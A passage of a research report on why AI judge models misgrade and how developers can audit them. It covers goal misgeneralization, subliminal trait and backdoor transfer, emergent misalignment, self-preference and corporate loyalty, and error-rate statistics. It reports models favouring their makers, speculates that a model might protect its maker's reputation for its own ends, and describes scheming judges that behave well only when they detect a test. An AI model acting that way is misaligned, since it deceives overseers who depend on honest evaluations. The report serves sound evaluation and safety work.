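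Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CoinRun. The agent could have learned to move right or to move to the wall, and either goal would produce the same behavior on ordinary levels. The researchers therefore built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. It carried on through the wall in all 114 cases, so "move right" was the better description. The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The corresponding test for a judge needs signs of effort that never appeared in training, which are hard to find for a model that has read much of the internet.

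Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to decide whether behaviour is goal-directed. Let τ be a sequence of actions. They compare two probabilities:

- p_agent(τ), the probability of those actions from an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over the possible rewards,
- p_device(τ), the probability of the same actions from a fixed rule, averaged over the possible rules.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model earns little of the intended reward in a new setting, but its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of a goal than by fixed responses to inputs. In a small grid world, a method that compares these two explanations gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a model was pursuing a goal when it reliably walked to the goal's old location. The probability was about 7% for a model that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

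Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical for large systems. It would also reveal little about a judge that replies with one letter. Such a judge gives the same verdicts whether it pursues "choose the list" as a reward or follows it as a rule, so the result would depend mostly on which explanation the researcher already considered more likely. The distinction is more meaningful when a model takes many steps and has to find new ways around obstacles.

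The behaviour of current judges looks more like a collection of habits than the pursuit of a goal. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. When a note said that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by an average of 1.6 points. It also lowered its score, by nearly half a point, when the note was favourable, whereas a judge with the goal of siding with the majority should have raised it.

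For each cue, Xu and colleagues also found a direction in the judge model's internal activity that correlated with biased scores. Pushing the activity in that direction reproduced the bias on ordinary answers, and pushing it the other way brought biased scores nearly back to normal. Using the direction for a different cue had less than half the effect, but still about three to four times the effect of a random direction. The cues therefore work partly through separate mechanisms, as the habit account predicts, and partly through a shared one. The shared mechanism could reflect a common goal, or it could just be how the model lowers a score.

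Measuring how consistent a judge's errors are only partly tests whether it has learned a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly and divided their errors into a consistent part and a part that varied from run to run. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the share that varied, which is some evidence against steady pursuit of a wrong goal in long tasks. But consistent errors can't show that a judge has a goal, because a habit also produces them.

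*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that known examples of goal misgeneralization are far too mild to support predictions of catastrophe, and that many depend on very simple systems. It discusses another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent collected keys it didn't need instead of opening the chests that earned rewards. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This is a fair objection to predictions of catastrophe, but a mild error is enough for a judge to approve a faulty change. The Qwen and Llama models that reasoned correctly and then chose A also show that a model can work out the right answer and still not act on it.

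### Whether the difference matters to the principals

For any single verdict, it hardly matters to the principals whether an evaluator misgrades out of habit or because it pursues a wrong goal. Arguing that the evaluator is unable to scheme rules out neither cause. But Langosco and colleagues warn that advanced systems pursuing a wrong goal may seek power or deceive their operators, and such deception would be scheming.

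Whether the judge has a few separate habits or a broader goal matters more when the principals decide what to test. If it has separate habits, testing the known ones (length, lists, tone and agreement) could find most of the problem. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a simple test for tone in which wrong answers use phrases such as "definitively established" and correct answers hedge. A judge with a broader goal may pass all of these tests and still reward some sign of quality that nobody thought to test.

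But correcting one of an evaluator's habits can fail to improve the model trained on its scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using scores from a reward model, with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter but also overconfident, and the model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred without the penalty. This doesn't require the reward model to have a goal, only another weakness that the trained model can exploit once longer answers stop earning higher scores.

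Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a correction removes a bias or moves it elsewhere. This holds even if the testers know the correct score for every answer, because the problem appears only in the new answers that a model learns to write. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to show whether the bias was removed or moved.

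In the running example, the developer could stop the older model from rewarding thorough notes by removing them before it grades the code. But if the older model also favours confident comments within the code, the newest model could learn from its grades to write more of them. Faulty changes would then pass because of their comments. The correction would still appear to work in a test on old changes with the notes removed.

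## Dispositions inherited from training data

A judge can also pick up a trait from its training data that no reward or label encouraged and nobody meant to teach. Such a trait is an inherited disposition. Suppose the developer in the running example fine-tunes its older model on 10,000 code reviews that another model wrote, to improve the older model's grading. Staff read a sample, agree with the verdicts and see nothing odd in the wording. The older model could still acquire one of the other model's traits, such as leniency toward confident authors, even if no review mentions it.

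Most of the evidence comes from models' conversational responses, such as which animal they name as their favourite. Only a few studies tested models as graders, so most conclusions about AI judges in this area are extrapolations.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original experiment and repeats part of it. The researchers give one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt stating that it loves owls. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a second copy, the student,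 on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. They train a control student on numbers that the model wrote without the owl prompt.

In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, student models tended to adopt the teacher model's favourite animal. The researchers also tested misalignment as the trait, and used computer code and written reasoning as training data.

The effect can be very large, but it varies by trait and model. When van der Weijden and colleagues used Donald Trump as the teacher's favourite politician, the student, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

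Inspecting the numbers would probably not have revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Both datasets had the same unusual peaks, mostly at numbers with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and one small training step then increases the teacher's preference for owls. If the student takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it can't move away from the teacher's change and will usually move towards it. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore also tends to push the student towards liking owls.

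The reasoning is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η then changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between the two changes is

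Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative. If the two models start from different parameters, each has its own J, so the overlap is no longer a square and the student could move in either direction.

The theorem gives the direction of the first step but not the size of the final effect. A real student takes thousands of steps and trains on a filtered sample of text rather than the teacher's full output probabilities. In most of the experiments, the teacher's trait also comes only from its system prompt, which doesn't change its parameters.

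Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of subliminal learning from prompted teachers. A steering vector is a list of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated one for each trait by subtracting the model's average activity under a neutral prompt from its average activity under the trait prompt. When they removed this vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a teacher with no trait prompt, the student acquired the trait.

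During training, the student develops a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not change the model's favourite animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

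Blank and colleagues think a vector for "cat" has two kinds of effect. It makes the model talk about cats, and it slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which digit comes next. The second kind of effect differs from model to model. A student with the same parameters as its teacher can best reproduce the altered digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. In a different model, the vector for cats alters other digits, so learning it wouldn't help that model reproduce the teacher's numbers. To test this, they checked whether a model's own vectors helped it predict another model's text. OLMo-3-7B's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

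A trait that a simple classifier misses can sometimes still be recovered from the data. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave teachers a trait through a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. They then trained a single new vector on the teacher's numbers, using an unmodified copy of the model. The new vector was very similar to the original, and when it was added to the model, another model could describe the hidden bias from the resulting answers. This method requires access to the right starting model, and the trait may have been easier to recover because a vector had produced it.

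### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a particular method of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r sets how thin the matrices are. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

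Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning rose and then fell as the rank increased. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. At rank 32, removing the default system prompt used in training reduced wolf mentions from 50% to 13% of answers.

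The replies have weakened the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, but low ranks work best with a much larger one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reproduces their curve, then tunes the learning rate separately for each rank. With this tuning, the dip at low ranks disappears and the lowest ranks transfer the trait most strongly. The effect falls steadily as the rank rises, and Nief and colleagues also found that higher ranks transfer less.

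In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), higher ranks made less difference. Across six traits, students became about 48 times as likely to give the trait's answer at rank 8 and about 31 times as likely at rank 256 (converted from average changes in log-probability). Students fully fine-tuned on cat data still generated cats more often than the original model did.

Morgulis and Hewitt revised their paper in response to Nief and colleagues, and also found transfer under full fine-tuning. This is only a partial answer because the teachers were steered with vectors, which transfer traits more strongly than prompts do. With prompted teachers, they found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, even with LoRA. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

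Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, but fine-tuning with LoRA does seem to make it much more likely. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning GPT models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses, so nobody outside the company can say how far this applies to those results. LoRA is also common, particularly in commercial fine-tuning services, so a developer that adapts a judge cheaply may well be using the riskiest method.

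### A judge trained on another model's outputs

For the developer in the running example, the risk of subliminal learning depends mainly on whether the model that wrote the 10,000 reviews shares a starting point with the older model. Subliminal learning is unlikely if the newest model wrote them and the developer trained it from scratch, but much more likely if they came from another fine-tuned version of the older model. Versions that have gone through different post-training may still be close enough for a trait to transfer. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from each of two OLMo-3 models, an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model, helped predict the other model's text, although they did not test whether a trait would transfer between them.

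A judge trained on another model's reviews can learn that model's tastes through ordinary imitation, even if the two models had different starting points. Unlike random numbers, reviews have meaning, so the judge can learn these tastes directly from the qualities praised in them. The preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured also occurred between models from different companies.

A judge might inherit abilities and hidden behaviours from its training data, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student built on the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. The paper also reports that backdoors transferred. These are hidden behaviours that a particular input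 triggers, as in Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agent. A judge could in principle acquire one even if the trigger never appears in its training data.

These experiments did not measure grades, but indirect evidence suggests that grades could change too. Xu and colleagues found directions in a judge's internal activity that produce biased scores, and Blank and colleagues found that students learn their teacher's steering vector even when the vector is random. A teacher whose activity is shifted in a direction that raises scores might therefore pass on its leniency through harmless-looking text. Researchers could test this by prompting a teacher to be an easy grader, having it write number sequences, and measuring the false pass rate of a student trained on them.

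If the extrapolation holds, Nief and colleagues' results on prompts suggest that a judge could show an inherited trait under one system prompt and hardly at all under another. A developer that tests the judge with a short custom prompt but deploys it with the default prompt from training could miss the trait even if the judge hides nothing.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Unlike subliminal learning, where the training data look harmless, emergent misalignment starts from data with a visible but narrow fault and changes the model's behaviour far beyond it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful responses to general prompts unrelated to code. The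 effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational caused the change. Exposure to insecure code is therefore not enough to explain the result, and the code's apparent purpose seems to matter. One interpretation is that a model trained to provide insecure code without comment learns to act like an assistant that doesn't care about harm, while an educational request gives the same code an innocent explanation.

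Later work suggests that this is a general feature of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in 2025 across several model families, sizes and training set-ups, so a small judge could also be affected. Betley and colleagues have since shown that the broad change need not be harmful. In their work, models fine-tuned on nineteenth-century bird names sometimes answered as if they lived in the nineteenth century. Misalignment can also pass subliminally from a teacher model to a student model, although Morgulis and Hewitt describe the effects as modest and the resulting misconduct as general rather than targeted.

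The original experiment used code rather than verdicts as training examples, and general prompts rather than grading tasks as tests, so applying its result to judges is an extrapolation. A developer that trains a judge to find security faults has to show it a lot of insecure code. If each example comes with the correct verdict, the training resembles the educational version of the experiment, which was harmless. If many of the verdicts are wrong, the judge learns to approve dangerous code without comment, which is closer to the harmful version. The obvious effect would be a higher false pass rate on that kind of code, but emergent misalignment could also make the judge careless about other kinds of harm, which a test on code alone would miss.

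A judge that changed in this way would not need to scheme. The models in these experiments misbehaved openly, which takes no planning, so a model that failed every test of stealth capability could still have the problem.

### Leanings from ordinary text

Models can also pick up a bias from the text they are trained on before fine-tuning, which is far larger than the fine-tuning data. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies of how government control of the media affects models through their training data. Models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. For example, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when prompted in Chinese than when given the same prompts in English. The text available in each language was enough to produce this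 result, even if developers did not intend it.

These studies measured answers to questions, but other researchers have found a national leaning in models' evaluations. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* discusses a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale, in which models made 192,000 assessments of statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely with one another when the prompt didn't identify a statement's author. When the prompt attributed a statement to a Chinese person, every model agreed with it less, especially DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

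This is direct evidence that a label can change a model's assessment of identical text. The source of the leaning is less certain, since Germani and Spitale varied the labels and not the training data. The DeepSeek result also shows that a developer can't infer a judge's leanings from where its maker is based. Spitale concludes that models should be "useful assistants, but never judges", which goes further than the experiment requires. A judge can't react to the author's nationality if neither the label nor the text reveals it.

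### The judge's character

Companies now train their models to have a certain character, such as being curious or warm. They do this for conversation, but the same model may later serve as a judge. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models trained to have different characters to grade the same stories, and found that a model's character affected the scores it gave.

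This is the closest test so far of the concern in this section, because the training gave each model a character and the change in grading was a side effect. Judges only slightly favoured stories by authors that shared their character, or by authors from their own model family. They were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family. Character therefore affected how a judge scored stories in general more than whose stories it preferred.

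Such a shift can matter even if it affects every author equally. Suppose two judges rank the same work in the same order, and so agree on every pairwise comparison, but one scores each piece half a point higher on a 10-point scale. If the pass mark is 7, the more generous judge passes work that the other fails with scores between 6.5 and 7. In safety review, that borderline work may contain the faults that are hardest to see.

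Garg's result does not show which character grades best, because stories have no correct grades to compare against. It also does not show that character would change a verdict on code, where grading depends less on taste.

Some evaluation methods assume that models with good character are also better judges. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has models judge one another's behaviour against a written set of values, and gives more weight to the verdicts of models that score well themselves. This weighting makes sense if a model that acts on certain values also recognises them better in others. If character instead makes a judge generally harsher or kinder, a model could gain weight for its good behaviour without being a more accurate judge.

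Garg was partly concerned that the best monitor for a model may be one built on the same base. Such a monitor may understand the model's inner workings better than an outsider would, but it may also share the model's values and blind spots. The judge in Garg's experiment showed only slight favouritism towards models like itself, which is reassuring about that bias but is weaker evidence about shared blind spots.

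### Favour towards the judge's maker

A judge may also favour the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested how models discuss their makers' controversies, having registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts that asked, for example, whether the author was trustworthy, whether the user should boycott the company, or how bad the story made it look. Judge models from the same seven companies then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company.

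Some models are more favourable than others to everyone, and stories vary in how bad they are, so Finke and Casper adjusted for the model, the story, the prompt and the judge. They then estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to their own maker than those factors would predict. The estimate ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. They used the same method to check whether judges scored answers differently when the story was about the judge's own maker.

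| Company | Extra favour when its models discuss it | Shift when its models judge answers about it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.003 (−0.023 to +0.022) |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.007 (−0.012 to +0.045) |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | −0.005 (−0.023 to +0.013) |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.001 (−0.013 to +0.017) |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | +0.016 (−0.010 to +0.038) |
| Meta | −0.003 | +0.004 (−0.016 to +0.020) |
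| Google | −0.011 | −0.004 (−0.019 to +0.013) |

Only the first four of the seven companies had models that were clearly kinder to their makers. The figure for xAI corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and the figure for OpenAI to about 0.14, a difference that a user would be unlikely to notice in a single conversation. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models also questioned whether bad news was real more often when it was about Anthropic (22% of answers) than when it was about other companies (9%).

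No company's models showed a clear bias as judges. For the four companies whose models were partial, the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a shift as large as the one in discussion. This evidence about judging is direct but narrow. The judges measured how favourable an answer was to a company rather than how good it was. The analysis compared stories about the judge's maker with other stories, so it did not test whether judges were more lenient towards answers written by their maker's models. That leniency is the greater worry when an older model grades a newer one from the same company.

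Discussing and grading also overlap more than the table suggests. For one prompt, models had to rate the seriousness of a story from 0 to 10, and for others they had to say whether its author had treated the company fairly. Those are evaluations, and the models that did them are in the table's first column of figures. Finke and Casper's main estimate combines all 25 prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the favour appeared in those answers. If the developer in the running example asked its older model to review a report critical of the company, the task would resemble these prompts at least as much as the judges' task.

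Whether a judge knows who made it may also matter. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models strongly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, but that this preference vanished when they were accessed through an API, where they often didn't know which model they were. When the prompt told a model that it was a competitor's, the preference moved to the competitor. The same pattern appeared when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for security software. Leaving the judge's identity out of the prompt could therefore reduce the risk, but Finke and Casper's prompts didn't name the model either, and models from four companies still favoured their makers.

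Finke and Casper could not tell why the models favour their own makers. A company might have trained the bias in on purpose. It might have arisen by accident, for instance from internal documents in the training data in which employees speak well of their employer. Or a model might have reasoned that protecting its maker's reputation serves its own ends. Only the last explanation requires strategic reasoning, so evidence that a judge can't scheme makes only that one less likely. Each of the four companies' newest model was its least biased, or tied for least. Companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may more often recognise that they are being tested.

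## Testing and correcting a judge that is not scheming

An inability argument does let the developer rely more on test results. A scheming judge could grade honestly whenever the material looked like a test, so a good score would show little about how it grades in real use. A judge that can't scheme won't behave well only during tests, so if it approves 5% of the faulty changes in a fair test, it will probably approve about 5% of similar faulty changes in real use.

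The developer should also test the judge with the prompt, settings and conversation format used in practice, because a judge's behaviour can vary with these conditions even if it is not scheming. An inherited trait may appear under one system prompt and hardly at all under another, and a judge may be more lenient when the work it is grading appears in the judge's own turn of the conversation.

### When a good test result doesn't carry over

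New kinds of output are the most obvious problem. A judge that has reviewed only code written by people may do much worse on code written by a model, as in the earlier example of a judge that learned to reward thorough notes. Rare faults are another problem, because testing a judge on three hundred ordinary bugs reveals little about whether it would notice a subtle flaw in the code that monitors other AI systems, which could do far more damage than an ordinary bug.

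Errors in the gold labels can make the measured false pass rate too high or too low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. The human reviewers find all 20 but also wrongly label 2% of the sound changes as faulty, which adds about 20 more. Half of the changes labeled faulty are then sound. A judge that makes no mistakes passes them, so its measured false pass rate is about 50%. If the reviewers instead miss the same faults as the judge, its approvals of those changes count as correct and the measured rate is too low.

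The test result can also become outdated if the developer trains the graded model on the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge always catches 98 of every 100 faults and always misses the other two, so its false pass rate is 2%. If training removes every fault that the judge catches and leaves the rest, the false pass rate becomes 100%, although the judge hasn't changed. A test set from before the training would still give 2%. To measure the new rate, the developer needs fresh outputs from the trained model, with gold labels that played no part in the training.

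### An audit, step by step

The developer in the running example would start with a random sample of the changes that the older model has reviewed, including the approved ones that nobody checks. A random sample will contain few serious faults, so the developer also needs faults from past incidents and faults planted by staff. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, which is a reason to report them separately.

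*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a similar separation at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. The company runs 21 judges that look for problems such as risks to students' safety. It uses one synthetic dataset to measure how often the judges raise a flag, and another containing only egregious failures to check that they still catch the worst cases after each adjustment.

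The sample should include work by the judge itself, related models, unrelated models and people, preferably on the same tasks so that difficulty doesn't explain the differences between groups. Related models need their own group because some judges favor them too. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges' scores with expert annotations on more than 5,000 answers and found that some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overrated both their own outputs and those of their model family. An audit that compared a judge's own work with all other work, including that of related models, would understate the bias. For the judge's own wrong answers, the substitution test gives the right comparison.

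The gold labels should come from people or tests that don't see the judge's verdict. A second reviewer can then check the cases where the judge and the label disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. Checking only the disagreements would correct label errors that count against the judge but leave errors that the judge and the label share.

With labels in hand, the developer can change one feature of the material at a time and count how many verdicts change.

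| Change to the material | Cause of misgrading that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Put another author's name on the same work | Favouring a name or a maker |
| Swap the order of two answers | Position bias |
| Rewrite the work in another model's style | Familiar wording or self-recognition |
| Move the work from the judge's own turn to a user's message | Leniency towards its own recent work |
| Remove notes, lists or confident phrases | A wrong standard learned in training |
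| Plant the same fault in code by an unrelated author | If the judge still misses it, a gap in its knowledge |
| Replace a short custom system prompt with the default one | An inherited trait that depends on the prompt |

Some verdicts will change by chance, so the audit needs a control in which the judge sees the same material twice. If 4% of verdicts change on a repeat and 11% change when the author's name is changed, about 7 percentage points are due to the name. Rewriting the work can also alter its quality, so a person or a test should confirm that the fault is still there and that nothing else has broken.

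Finally, the developer should report false passes and wrong rejections for each group, because an average can hide a high error rate in the group that matters. Suppose the judge approves 15 of 300 faulty changes, or 5%. Staff wrote 240 of them, and the judge approved 3, or about 1%. The newest model wrote the other 60, and the judge approved 12, or 20%. The developer is using the judge to review the newest model's work, so the relevant figure is 20%.

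### How many bad cases are enough

If a judge's false pass rate is f, and its errors on different cases are independent, the chance that it catches every one of n bad cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for f:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a judge misses none of n = 300 bad cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate, f, is 0.99%. A judge with a true miss rate of 1% or higher would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time. The limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. The table gives the same 95% upper limit for tests with a few misses.

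| Bad cases tested | No misses | 1 miss | 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 19.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |

Only bad cases count towards n. In the running example, the older model reviews 5,000 changes a year and 100 have a serious fault, so collecting 300 bad cases from real use would take three years. To support a false pass rate of 1 in 10,000, which a strict limit on mistakes might require, the judge would have to catch about 30,000 faults without missing one, and real use would take 300 years to produce that many. Planted faults can speed this up, but no realistic audit can show that one judge is that reliable.

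Sampling approved work is easier but reveals less about the false pass rate. If people examine 300 approved changes and find no serious fault, they can be fairly confident that less than 1% of approvals are bad. The older model approves at most about 4,900 changes a year, so those approvals could still include up to 49 bad changes, nearly half of the year's faulty ones.

The cases also have to differ from one another. If staff made the 300 cases by rewording each of 30 faults ten times, the judge will probably treat the ten versions of a fault alike, and the upper limit will be closer to the 9.5% for 30 cases. Dividing the cases into groups also raises the upper limit for each group. With 300 cases spread evenly over six groups, the test can only show that each group's rate is below about 6%.

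### Correcting a measured rate

Once the developer knows how often the judge errs, it can estimate how much bad work is in a batch that nobody has labelled. Let b be the true share of bad outputs, c the share of bad outputs that the judge catches, and g the share of good outputs that it passes. The judge flags bad outputs that it catches and good outputs that it wrongly rejects, so the share it flags is

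F = b × c + (1 − b) × (1 − g)

Solving for b gives

b = (F + g − 1) ÷ (c + g − 1)

If the judge flags 10% of a batch as bad, catches 80% of bad outputs and passes 95% of good ones, the true share of bad outputs is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In a batch of 10,000 outputs, about 667 are bad. The judge flags 533 of them and approves 133. It also flags 467 good outputs, so nearly half of its flags are wrong. With the correction, the developer can estimate fairly well how many bad outputs got through, but can't tell which of the 9,000 approved outputs they are.

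A lenient judge can make a batch look much better than it is. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test of 14 judges that recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. If a judge with roughly these rates flagged 10% of a batch as bad, the corrected estimate of the bad share would be (0.10 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.25 + 0.96 − 1), or about 29%.

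Some evidence suggests that corrections of this kind work. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a regression that models each judge's two rates, using five datasets with human labels. The regression's largest error was 1.2%, less than half that of the best method that only combined the judges' votes.

The formula breaks down in several situations:

- The judge catches fewer faults in the new batch than in the audit. If c has fallen from 80% to 40%, the true bad share in the first example is 14.3%, more than twice the estimate.
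- Bad outputs are rare and g is uncertain. If the 95% comes from 200 good outputs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%, and the estimate of b then ranges from 1.4% to 9.1%.
- The judge is close to useless. One that flags good and bad outputs equally often has c + g = 1, so the formula divides by zero, and slightly better judges give wildly unstable answers.
- The judge flags less of the batch than its usual rate of wrong rejections. If it flags only 3%, the estimate is −2.7%, which is impossible. This can happen by chance in a small batch, but in a large one it probably means that g has changed.

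The developer should estimate c and g separately for each graded model, because they can differ by author. A correction based on how well the older model catches staff errors could badly underestimate the number of faults in the newest model's code.

### Comparing one quality at a time

Correcting the total doesn't fix the individual mistakes, so some researchers try to reduce those by changing what they ask the judge to do. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked whichever answer won on at least three. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression more easily than it sways five specific choices.

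They tested this on four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The bias of the other three therefore fell by less than a fifth on average. Even LongCat's bias remained just above 0.08, the threshold Yang and colleagues use for substantial bias.

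The judges were still about as good at identifying a clearly better answer, so the fairer verdicts don't seem to have come from guessing. But the bias score also falls when a judge's verdicts on close pairs become less stable, even if the judge is no fairer. Yang and colleagues don't report how stable the verdicts were under the new prompt, so instability could explain some of the reduction. The method costs more to run but is easy to try because it needs no retraining. A developer should check that it lowers the false pass rate and not just the bias score.

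### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges pick their own wrong answers less often if they reason first. The judges gave a verdict immediately, after short reasoning, or after long reasoning. On the maths problems, the short reasoning was about 100 to 240 tokens long and the long reasoning about 800 to 1,500. The figures for each condition show how often each judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right.

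| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% → 22.8% → 15.3% | 48.1% → 41.2% → 40.2% | 65.4% → 21.1% → 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% → 21.2% → 17.6% | 73.4% → 68.5% → 61.9% | 44.1% → 34.8% → 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 19.3% → 17.0% | 63.6% → 40.4% → 33.1% | 47.7% → 32.7% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% → 27.0% → 24.0% | 68.4% → 63.3% → 53.1% | 53.6% → 41.5% → 12.9% |
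| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% → 56.2% → 34.6% | 76.0% → 57.1% → 55.9% | 50.2% → 30.1% → 5.4% |

Every judge improved on every benchmark, most clearly on programming and least on factual questions. This makes sense, since reasoning can help a judge find a bug in a program but can't help it recall a fact it never learned. The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is cleaner because it uses the same model. For long reasoning, Chen and colleagues switched to related models that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so both the judge and the length of its reasoning changed.

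When Roytburg and colleagues used the substitution test, however, reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but raised it for the Qwen models and on MMLU. Yang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

These findings can all be true because reasoning helps a judge find mistakes but may help more with other models' mistakes than with the judge's own. Suppose that without reasoning, a judge picks its own wrong answers 60% of the time and another model's wrong answers 50% of the time, and that reasoning lowers these rates to 40% and 20%. The judge makes fewer errors of both types, but its extra preference for its own wrong answers doubles from 10 percentage points to 20. A developer who wants to accept fewer bad changes should still choose the judge that reasons and have it grade another model's work.

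### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Ratings can also be corrected after the judges have given their verdicts, without gold labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models judge one another's answers and calculated Elo ratings from each judge's verdicts. After each comparison, a model's rating changes as follows:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is normally 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is fixed. UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the result with a value between 0 and 1. The network compares both answers with the judge's own answer, so it can give less weight to a verdict that may reflect the judge's own style. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges.

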